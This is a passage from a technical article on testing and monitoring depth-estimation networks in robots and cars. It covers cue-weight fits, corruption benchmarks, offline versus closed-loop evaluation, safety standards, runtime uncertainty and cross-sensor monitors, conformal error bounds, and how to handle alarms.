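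Suppose position implies 20 m, size implies 40 m and the model returns 22 m. If c is zero and the weights add up to 1, the size weight is log(22/20) / log(40/20), or about 0.14, and the position weight is 0.86. With real data, it is better to fit c and both weights freely. A nonzero c points to a constant scale error. Weights that add up to less than 1 suggest that something the tester did not change, such as the background, is limiting how much the estimate changes. The fit needs pictures in which the two cues conflict, because when Zₚ and Zₛ are equal, only the sum of the weights can be determined.

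A single pair of weights can mislead. For example, a model might follow position in half of the pictures and size in the other half. The fit would give each cue a weight of 0.5, which implies an estimate of 28 m, although the model only returns 20 m or 40 m. Plotting the individual estimates would reveal this.

The weights may also change with distance, because the relative accuracy of the cues does. Suppose a network typically misplaces the horizon by 5 pixels, and real object heights typically differ by 10% from the assumed ones. The position formula is then off by about 8% at 20 m and 25% at 60 m, while the size formula is off by 10% at both. If the errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each cue by the inverse of its squared error. Position should then get a weight of 0.59 at 20 m and 0.14 at 60 m, so a single weight fitted to both distances would be wrong at each.

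The size of the conflict between cues also matters. Doubling one cue makes a car look implausibly small or large, and a network may treat that car differently from a van 20% taller than expected. Conflicts of 10% or 20% are harder to measure but closer to what a robot encounters.

If the network misses an object, as MonoDepth missed the fridge, the tester should leave that picture out of the fit and count the miss separately, because the depth map contains the distance of the road behind the object. For a model that predicts relative depth with an unknown scale, the tester can replace the distance in metres with the ratio of the object's depth to that of an unedited surface. If the offset is also unknown, this ratio has no fixed meaning.

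### What each kind of test can find

| Test | What it can find | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects | Separate effects of size and position in real photos | Effects of the camera's pose, and of the editing unless there is a control |
| Simulation | The effect of any single change, with exact true depth | Whether real images give the same result |
| Digital zoom | The response to focal length, without measured distances | Whether size or position caused the response |
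| Sweeps of camera height and tilt | Errors that a new or loose mount would cause | Which cue is at fault, because the whole view changes |
| Image corruptions | Sensitivity to fog, blur, noise and compression | Reliance on position or size |
| Attribution maps | Which pixels affect the output | Which property of those pixels matters |
| Closed-loop trials | Whether errors lead to collisions or failed tasks | The cause of a failure, and how often rare failures occur |

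*RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published corruption test of depth networks. The researchers applied 18 corruptions to KITTI images at five levels of severity, and 15 of them to indoor photos, then tested 42 networks. Their error score is (AbsRel − δ1 + 1) / 2, so a perfect network scores 0. Monodepth2 scored about 0.12 on clean images and averaged 0.256 across the corruptions. Networks that did better on clean images were no more robust to corruption, and sometimes less so.

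Here too, an average can hide a weakness. A network called DIFFNet had 5% less error than Monodepth2 when averaged over all the corruptions. Its error was 21% lower in bad weather and poor light but 25% higher under blur and other sensor faults, which would make it a poor choice for a robot whose camera shakes.

Training on the corruptions does not replace this check. When Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Monodepth2 on one corruption, it usually improved on that corruption, but fine-tuning on severe weather or motion effects made it worse on others. A team that trains on simulated fog should therefore test on conditions other than simulated fog.

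In a check on realism, the fine-tuned network also did better on other driving datasets, especially Foggy Cityscapes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fog in Foggy Cityscapes is itself synthetic. The benchmark also applies only one corruption at a time, and its networks were trained only on KITTI or indoor photos, so the scores provide little evidence about current foundation models.

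Fog and noise leave each object at its usual vertical position and size in the image. A network that had memorised which pixel row goes with which distance could therefore still use that cue in almost every corrupted image. It could rank among the most robust networks in the benchmark and still fail when installed on a different car.

Attribution maps have a different limitation, which is that they can leave out pixels the network uses. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, used the same kind of mask as the indoor comparison of ResNet-50 and SegFormer described earlier. At the setting chosen for their analysis, the mask kept 36% of the pixels in indoor photos, and the depth network's typical error rose from 0.56 m to 0.76 m, so the hidden pixels had also contributed something to its estimates.

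On KITTI, the masks always kept the area around the vanishing point. Hu and colleagues suggest that the vanishing point may be a good guide to the layout of the road, or that the training may have emphasised distant areas because errors there are large in metres. In one photo, the masks kept a guard rail but dropped an equally sharp white line on the road.

The masks also kept the insides of small objects, and Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise these objects and use their size. The pasted-car results of van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the networks they tested don't rely on size. A map can't establish whether a network uses an object's size, so maps are more useful for suggesting what to test next. If a map highlights the robot's own bumper, for instance, the tester should cover the bumper and run the network again.

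### Whether offline scores predict robot performance

A cue test measures errors in a depth map. Whether those errors lead to a crash depends on the rest of the robot, and evidence is mixed on how well offline scores predict crashes.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two driving models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison with 82 policies on 36 simulated routes. The best existing offline score had a correlation of 0.61 with driving quality, which accounts for about 37% of the variation. Giving more weight to errors on images where the policy was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. These policies output steering and planned paths, so the result applies to depth networks only by analogy.

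Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, found a much closer link when they connected 16 LiDAR detectors to the same planner and compared average precision with the number of collisions. The correlation was 0.90, and it rose to 0.955 when nearby objects counted for more. But they calculated the offline scores from the same drives in which the collisions happened, so there was no distribution shift between the two measurements. Half of the detectors were also trained for only half as long, which probably widened the range of quality and strengthened the correlation. Offline scores may well predict driving when the test data come from the conditions in which the car will drive, but a shortcut causes trouble when those conditions differ.

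*BenchDepth* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual scores for depth models with five tasks that use depth, such as stereo matching and mapping from video. The ranking of the eight models depended on the task. MiDaS came first at reconstructing a scene from one photo and seventh at improving stereo matching, while MoGe came second at stereo matching and last or nearly last at reconstruction, mapping and depth completion. None of the tasks involved a robot. In several, the researchers also trained the rest of the system on each model's depth, so the system could learn to correct a constant error that would reach a robot's planner unchanged.

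The most direct evidence comes from simulated robot arms. In *Toward Agentic Robotics*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took robot programs written by language models and ran each with three sources of depth: the simulator's own depth camera, Depth Anything V2 working from one image, and matching between two calibrated views. Only the depth source changed, and each source had 3,720 trials. The error columns give the median relative error.

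| Benchmark | Error, one image | Error, two views | Success, depth camera | Success, one image | Success, two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO and variants | 6.7% | 2.4% | 93.4% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| RoboMME | 4.8% | 2.6% | 77.5% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| RoboTwin | 27.0% | 26.9% | 77.7% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| RoboCasa365 | 48.5% | 31.5% | 33.1% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| ManiSkill3 | 8.9% | 3.5% | 70.0% | 32.3% | 18.5% |

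Two-view depth had both the lower median error and the lower success rate on every benchmark, so an engineer who chose the depth source by median error would have chosen the worse one each time. Median error was probably a poor guide because it doesn't depend on how large the errors are in the worst half of the pixels. Two-view matching can be very accurate on patterned surfaces and very wrong on plain ones, and a few badly wrong pixels on the target are enough to ruin a grasp.

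Programs that sent the gripper straight to calculated coordinates lost 30 percentage points when depth estimated from a single image replaced the depth camera. Programs that called a learned policy for part of the movement lost only 10, probably because the policy could correct small errors using the colour image. But the two groups handled different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

Tests are more useful when the error measure fits the task. *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) reports that errors in an object's estimated 3D position predicted failed grasps well, while errors measured in the 2D image predicted them poorly. For driving, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid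 the resulting collision.

Offline scores of this kind do not include delay. *StereoPolicy* (2026) compared two policies on a real robot arm. The policy that used depth from a large stereo network picked up a banana in 1 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 for the policy that used the two camera images directly. The depth-based system was acting on outdated images, so its depth may have been accurate but late.

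Closed-loop trials include all of this, but a failed trial doesn't identify the cue. Error injection can connect cue tests to closed-loop trials. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts six types of false perception between the perception and control software of a simulated car, then records collisions and the smallest distance to another vehicle. Engineers could insert the errors from a cue test at the same point, for example by stretching every distance as a one-degree tilt would. They would learn how much error the planner can tolerate, and they wouldn't need a simulator that produces realistic camera images.

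### How many clean trials are enough

If a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For small p, the solution is close to

**p = 3 / n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and nothing stronger. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%. Supporting the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set for robots' protective functions, would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a single robot.

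Rare failures also make it hard to compare two systems. In *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), several perception systems each controlled a simulated car's brakes in 465 runs, and the number of collisions per system ranged from 2 to 8. If two equally safe systems had ten collisions between them, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would occur by chance about one time in nine. The smallest distance to another vehicle is more informative because it can be measured in every run, even those without a collision.

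The trials must also be independent with respect to the cause of failure. Suppose a network passes 300 trials, 30 on each of ten camera mounts. If the mount determines whether the network fails, the test has sampled only ten cases, and up to 26% of mounts could still cause failures. Consecutive video frames are even less independent.

Cue tests avoid part of this problem because testers create the rare condition on purpose. Suppose the camera is badly tilted in one run out of a thousand, and the robot always fails when it is. A team that made 300 ordinary runs would have a 74% chance of missing the failure, while a team that tilted the camera on purpose would find it on the first run. The second team would still have to estimate how often such a tilt happens in use, because the overall failure rate depends on how common each condition is as well as how often the robot fails under it.

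### Cue tests as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Three vehicle standards are relevant to what it should include about perception.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise even when no part is broken. Its central idea is the triggering condition. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards association ASAM, describes this as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and may lead to a hazard. For example, if a car's depth network relies on a fixed horizon and the car's nose dips when it brakes, the dip is a triggering condition because it makes the network overestimate distances. According to ASAM, developers have to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios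 and that other unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The clause on known scenarios covers sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. A sweep of camera tilts would fit under sensing, and trials with injected errors under the integrated system. For unknown scenarios, the evidence has to come largely from varied driving, and the 3/n bound limits what that evidence can show. A cue test can still help by turning an unknown condition into a known one before anyone encounters it on the road.

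ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for components that learn from data, including how developers specify and check the training data. Developers can use cue tests to justify these specifications. For example, if a network fails when the camera is 20 cm higher, they can require training images from a range of heights or restrict the network to one mount. UL 4600, written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is organised around a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Developers choose the tests and must justify their choice.

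A developer might claim that a car will stop in time even if its camera dips by one degree. In the earlier braking example, the planner decided to brake at an estimated 80 m and the car needed 78.2 m to stop, so it could tolerate an overestimate of only 2.3%. To support the claim, the developer would need to measure how far the camera tilts on the road, sweep the network over that range, and do closed-loop runs with the resulting errors. A network that relied on position and corrected for only 60% of the tilt, as MonoDepth did for the horizon, would estimate the distance to a vehicle 80 m away as about 120 m. The claim would fail, and the developer would have to change the network, stabilise the camera or add another sensor. The developer would also have to repeat the sweep after retraining the network or changing the lens, because either can change the cue weights.

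## Monitors that check depth while the robot runs

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that engineers thought to include, and hardware can change afterward, for example if a camera mount works loose. Robots therefore also need runtime monitors, which are separate checks during operation of whether a perception output can be trusted. A monitor cannot compare the output with the true depth, because the robot uses the network to estimate depth it does not already know.

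Most monitors instead check for uncertainty or disagreement, and a network that relies on a misleading cue may show neither. If the driving camera from the earlier examples dips by one degree and the network still uses the old horizon, it will place a car 20 m away at 25 m in every frame. A monitor that uses the same horizon will confirm the estimate. Which errors a monitor can catch therefore depends largely on what information it has that the depth network lacks or ignores.

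### Uncertainty estimates from the network itself

The simplest monitors use only the camera image and the depth network, and they return an uncertainty for each pixel. An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how far their estimates spread. A cheaper method, predicted variance, gives one network a second output σ alongside its depth estimate μ. For a pixel with correct depth d, training minimises

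**|μ − d| / σ + log σ**

A large σ shrinks the first term but raises the second. The average loss is lowest when σ equals the typical size of the error, so the network learns to predict its typical error on similar pixels.

Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, compared 11 methods of estimating uncertainty on KITTI, all built on the Monodepth2 network. For each test image they removed the most uncertain pixels, 2% at a time, and recalculated the AbsRel of the rest. The table gives the average reduction in AbsRel compared with removing pixels at random, so a negative value means the method did worse than random removal.

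| Source of the uncertainty | Trained on single-camera video | Trained on stereo pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the image and its mirror image | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Eight runs with random connections switched off (dropout) | 0.000 | −0.029 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| Predicted variance | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Predicted variance, learned from another network's depth maps | 0.026 | 0.035 |

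The ensemble was almost useless after video training but helpful after stereo training. Poggi and colleagues attribute this to the unknown scale in video training. Presumably each network learns a slightly different scale, so the spread of their predictions reflects those differences more than the errors. Training a second network on the first network's depth maps worked best for video, but this training treats any systematic error in those maps as correct.

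The test images came from the same car as the training images, so these results are weak evidence about performance with a changed camera. An ensemble can be badly overconfident after such a change. If eight networks all use the old horizon, they might estimate the car's distance at between 24.7 and 25.3 m, and the monitor would report an uncertainty of about 0.3 m when the error is 5 m. Poggi and colleagues trained each network in their ensemble on a random quarter of the training set, which varies the streets but not the camera's height or tilt.

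Object detectors can be overconfident in the same way. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested several detectors on unusual images. ("Depth" in the title refers to a network's layers, not to distance.) On pictures of tattoos, the detector RT-DETRx lost 69% of its accuracy while its estimated uncertainty barely changed. Faster R-CNN lost 76%, but its estimated uncertainty nearly doubled.

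Uncertainty maps may be better at marking local errors. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) compared five uncertainty methods on a depth foundation model, and in one example uncertainty rose around object boundaries and at two open doors. Such a map could keep a gripper away from a doubtful edge, but a scale error affects the middle of a surface as much as its edges. *UA-Depth* (2026), which restores faulty depth maps for robot arms, uses uncertainty inside the network to adjust how much the colour image and the sensor's readings influence each refinement step. It also cites a finding that the confidence values from one kind of depth completion network did not correlate significantly with the actual error.

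### Detecting unfamiliar images

Another kind of monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) adds a second decoder to an already trained depth network. Using only training images, this decoder learns to reconstruct each image from the features the depth network extracts. During operation, the monitor flags an image if the difference between it and its reconstruction, averaged over all pixels, exceeds a threshold.

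The evaluation used 652 KITTI test images and 300 unfamiliar images from each of three sources. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method failed to flag when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the KITTI images. All figures are for versions of Monodepth2 trained on KITTI.

| Unfamiliar images | Reconstruction | Mirror image | Predicted variance | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
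| Indoor scenes | 3% | 12% | 97% | 100% |
| Indian roads | 25% | 94% | 91% | 93% |
| Computer-generated streets | 2% | 82% | 99% | 98% |

Predicted variance worked well on familiar images but did worse than guessing at detecting the unfamiliar, computer-generated streets. Its AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, was 0.26 on these streets, while guessing scores 0.5. The network therefore usually predicted lower variance for these images than for familiar ones, although Monodepth2's relative depth error (AbsRel) is 0.305 on them and only 0.090 on KITTI.

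Reconstruction did much better, largely because the decoder reproduced the contours of unfamiliar images correctly but got their colours wrong. A tilted camera, or one mounted half a metre higher, still records asphalt and trees in their usual colours, so this detector would probably accept its images. It might also reject an image of an oddly coloured sunset even when the depth map is fine. None of the three sources tests a change in camera pose on its own.

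The method works only because the decoder depends on the depth network's features. When Hornauer and colleagues instead trained a network from scratch to compress and reconstruct KITTI images, it reconstructed unfamiliar images just as well and failed to flag 87% of them.

### Learning from past failures

A failure predictor learns from the perception system's past errors. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) built one for a wheeled robot that detected obstacles with two cameras. During data collection, the robot also carried a Kinect depth camera, and a program compared the two systems' results at points on the floor ahead. A network then learned to predict from small patches of one camera's image whether the two-camera system would detect an obstacle, miss one, report a false one or correctly mark the floor as free. Only training requires the Kinect, so a whole fleet can use a predictor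 trained on data from one robot that has it.

The recordings covered more than 1.4 km indoors and outdoors. The predictor was right about 90% of the time. When Rabiee and Biswas excluded the 30% of cases in which it was least certain, it was right more than 96% of the time. The predicted failures fell into two main groups, one caused by reflections and glare and the other by dark strips at the bottom of walls.

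Such a predictor can learn to recognize only the failures that the reference sensor reveals. If the stereo cameras and the Kinect both missed a glass door, the training label would be "correctly free", and the predictor would learn to classify the same mistake as correct.

Evidence that failure prediction helps a moving robot dates back at least to *Introspective Perception* (2016). With a failure predictor, a drone flying among trees at 1.5 m/s went farther on average before its pilot had to intervene.

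A good prediction score does not prove that a monitor detects perception errors. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested classifiers that predict which frames will have large path errors in VAD, a network that plans a car's path. A classifier that used the planner's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the internal activity to the second classifier brought no clear improvement. Such a classifier may mostly learn which manoeuvres are harder. A tilted camera changes neither the car's speed nor its command, so the classifier could easily miss it.

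### Checking the road against the camera's height

On flat ground, a depth map implies a height for the camera. For a road pixel y − yₕ rows below the horizon with an estimated distance Ẑ, the position formula gives

**Ŷ = (y − yₕ) Ẑ / f**

The monitor needs the depth map, the camera's calibration and the camera's measured height. It calculates Ŷ for many road pixels and raises an alarm if the typical value is too far from the measured height. The table shows this calculation for a car 20 m away, with the camera 1.65 m above the road in every row except the last.

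| Fault | Estimated distance | Implied height | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network makes every distance 25% too long | 25 m | 2.06 m | Yes |
| The camera dips by one degree, and network and monitor both keep the old horizon | 25 m | 1.65 m | No |
| A new lens halves the focal length, and network and monitor both keep the old value | 40 m | 1.65 m | No |
| The network misses the car and returns the road behind it | None | 1.65 m | No |
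| The camera moves to 0.95 m, and only the monitor has the new height | 35 m | 1.65 m | Yes |

These figures are calculated for a network that uses only the position formula. After the dip, the contact point lies 46.9 pixels below the old horizon instead of 59.5, so the network divides 1,190 by 46.9 and gets 25.4 m. The monitor gets 1.65 m again because it only reverses the network's calculation, multiplying 25.4 by 46.9 and dividing by 721.

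Fitting a plane to the estimated road, without assuming any pitch, doesn't solve the problem, because the network's mistake produces a perfectly flat road at the right height, parallel to the camera's axis. The monitor needs a separate measurement of the tilt, which a gyroscope can provide for sudden movements. An accelerometer alone would register braking at 6 m/s² as a tilt of about 31 degrees. On a hill, the camera's tilt relative to gravity also differs from its tilt relative to the road.

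### Comparing frames and crops

A moving camera films the same surfaces from several positions, and correct depth maps should place each surface at the same point in space. If the maps place a stationary chair at different points, at least one of them must be wrong. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) uses this kind of disagreement to estimate uncertainty. It takes the depth map and camera position for each frame and groups each map into a small number of three-dimensional blobs. It then finds earlier blobs that should cover the same part of the image and measures how far apart the matching blobs are.

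The test used 100 indoor sequences from a dataset that the network had not trained on. Calibration error is the gap between how often a network should be right, according to its stated uncertainty, and how often it is right. On two versions of this measure, an ensemble of ten networks scored 0.17 and 0.18. A single network with predicted variance scored 0.24 and 0.19, and adding the frame comparison reduced both figures to 0.13. The combination used 3% of the energy that the ensemble needed for its uncertainty estimates.

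Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss depth errors that stay the same from frame to frame. It also assumes a static scene, so a person walking past can raise the uncertainty even when the depth is correct.

As with the time to collision, a constant scale error cancels out if the software calculates the car's movement from the same depth maps, but wheel sensors can reveal it. Suppose every estimated distance is 25% too long and a car drives 2 m towards a parked vehicle 20 m away. The estimate falls from 25 m to 22.5 m, but a monitor that subtracts the 2 m measured by the wheel sensors from the first estimate gets 23 m.

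A monitor can compare the depth maps from altered copies of one image even when the robot is still. However, mirroring an image does not change an object's size or height in the picture, so an error from either cue appears in both depth maps and the comparison misses it. A crop taken higher or lower in the image can reveal that the network assumes a fixed horizon, and an enlarged crop can reveal that it responds wrongly to focal length. A network with either weakness shows it on almost every image, including those where its depth is accurate, so crop comparisons are more useful before deployment than for picking out dangerous frames while the robot runs.

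### Comparing the camera with another sensor

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tests a monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, then combines the results into a fourth output. For each pair of outputs, the monitor checks whether the number of obstacles agrees, whether matching obstacles lie within 2.5 m of each other, and whether they have the same class. Raising an alarm whenever any check failed gave the right result in 89% of cases.

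In one scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the LiDAR missed it. Over ten runs in varied light and weather, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds.

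The 2.5 m tolerance would be too loose for the earlier braking example, in which the car stops 1.8 m short of the obstacle. A 2.4 m distance error would pass the test but lead to a collision at about 10 km/h.

Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous faults their tests could always identify. The number is five if a test fails whenever either output is wrong, and three if a test may pass when both outputs are wrong. Under their weakest assumption about the tests, there is no guarantee.

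Shared causes of error matter even more for the miss rate. If two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same obstacle about one time in 10,000. If half of each sensor's misses come from the same cause, such as dense fog, that rises to about one in 200.

A second camera is a common choice for a cross-check, and stereo depth resisted the painted scenes described earlier, but repeated patterns can still fool it. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), patterns such as the stripes on a fence can make both classical stereo programs and AI models misjudge distance. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that this can also happen without an attacker. In one test, a repeated pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of it seem close enough to trigger a response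 such as braking. A robot that checked a learned stereo network against a classical stereo program could therefore get the same wrong distance from both. The team modified both kinds of system to handle repeated patterns and tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle.

Software can also make two sources of depth less independent. The combined network of Bartolomei and colleagues starts from a rescaled single-camera depth map and refines it using both cameras. Its agreement with the single-camera network is therefore weaker evidence that the depth is correct than agreement between plain stereo and the single-camera network would be.

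*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that fills in the failed pixels of its depth camera with learned depth. The robot first fits the learned depth to the working pixels, and it can produce a full depth map even when 80% of the pixels have failed. Because the fit forces the two sources to agree on the pixels it uses, a monitor should compare them on working pixels left out of the fit.

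A robot arm can check depth by touch. If the depth model estimates that a table is 66 cm away and the gripper touches it at 60 cm, the estimate was 10% too high, whichever cue caused the error. The arm has to approach slowly because it gets the measurement only on contact. The check also covers only the point touched, not nearby objects such as a wine glass.

### Error bounds from calibration data

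Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a bound on future ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to set an alarm threshold for aircraft, given a chosen miss rate ε. The basic procedure is to collect N errors on calibration data, sort them from smallest to largest, and take the error at position k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. A new error exceeds this value with probability at most ε, whatever the distribution of the errors.

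With 199 calibration images and an ε of 5%, k is 190. If the 190th smallest overestimate is 8%, a robot can divide its distance estimates by 1.08, and the corrected estimates will be too long at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. A camera that tilts after calibration breaks this condition. Sudhakar and colleagues note that their robot has no calibration data from the places where it will work. The guarantee also holds only on average. If one image in ten shows fog, the 5% of estimates allowed to exceed the bound could all come from foggy images, and half of the estimates in fog would then exceed it.

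*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) adapts the margin to visibility for drones in caves and collapsed buildings. Its error score is the amount by which a sensor overestimates the free space around a point. The drone adds this margin to its safety distance from every detected surface, and the margin grows as the LiDAR receives fewer reflections. At 90% coverage, a keep-out region that follows the shape of the walls left 10% more usable space than one without hollows. Computing power is not a serious obstacle, since the method in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) ran on a small ground robot's computer at under 30 W.

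Kim and Kim limit their guarantee to surfaces that are in range, in view and unobstructed, because no calibration can bound the error for an obstacle that no sensor detects. Two or more of their sensors overlapped in only 0.5% to 5% of the space near obstacles, so they mostly filled gaps in each other's coverage and rarely provided a cross-check. The LiDAR and thermal data in these tests were simulated.

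### False alarms and filtering

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. The thresholds in the comparison by Hornauer and colleagues reject 5% of familiar images, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous depth error occurs once in ten hours and the monitor always catches it, even the 0.1% rate would produce 360 false alarms for every real one, and an operator would soon ignore every alarm.

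A monitor raises fewer false alarms if it has to flag several frames before raising one. The table shows results for a hypothetical monitor that flags 0.1% of good frames and 80% of bad ones, with each frame flagged independently of the others.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Time between false alarms | Chance of catching a failure that lasts five frames | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged frame | 100 seconds | 99.97% | None |
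| Three of the last five frames | 4,600 hours | 94% | At least 0.2 s |
| Three frames in a row | 28,000 hours | 72% | At least 0.2 s |

In practice, false alarms are not independent, because the same reflection stays in view from one frame to the next. Suppose each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 36 false flags an hour then form 18 episodes, and a quarter of these last three frames or more. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would therefore still leave 4.5 false alarms an hour, compared with one every three years if they were independent.

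At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 m during a 0.2-second delay. If the car in the braking example had to wait that long for an alarm before braking, it would hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

### What the robot does after an alarm

Many alarms will be false, so the first response should do little harm when it is unnecessary. Slowing down is often a good choice. The car in the example needs 78.2 m to stop from 100 km/h but only 23 m from 50 km/h. If it starts braking at an estimated 80 m, it can stop in time from 100 km/h only if the estimate is no more than 2.3% too long, whereas from 50 km/h the estimate can be about 3.5 times the true distance.

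A robot can also look again, as the drone in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) does when it stops in a dead end and rotates in place until it finds a safe direction. Rotation brings new surroundings into view, but it hardly changes the camera's position, so it doesn't help distinguish a small nearby object from a large distant one. To check a doubtful distance, the drone would have to move sideways through space already known to be free.

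If a driver needs five seconds to understand the situation after being handed control, a car at 100 km/h travels 139 m in that time. In some of the Tesla crashes described earlier, the warning came far less than five seconds before impact.

An unexpected hard brake can also endanger the vehicles behind, as Rampazzi points out. Suppose a driver follows one second behind at 100 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The gap is 27.8 m, but the driver covers 41.7 m before braking, so the cars collide. If an alarm is doubtful and no other sensor detects an obstacle ahead, gentle braking is therefore safer than an emergency stop. Pulling over would get the car out of traffic, but the car would have to rely on the same perception that may be faulty.

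A hovering drone drains its battery and may need the suspect camera to hold its position. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing, so it has to back away or release the pressure instead.
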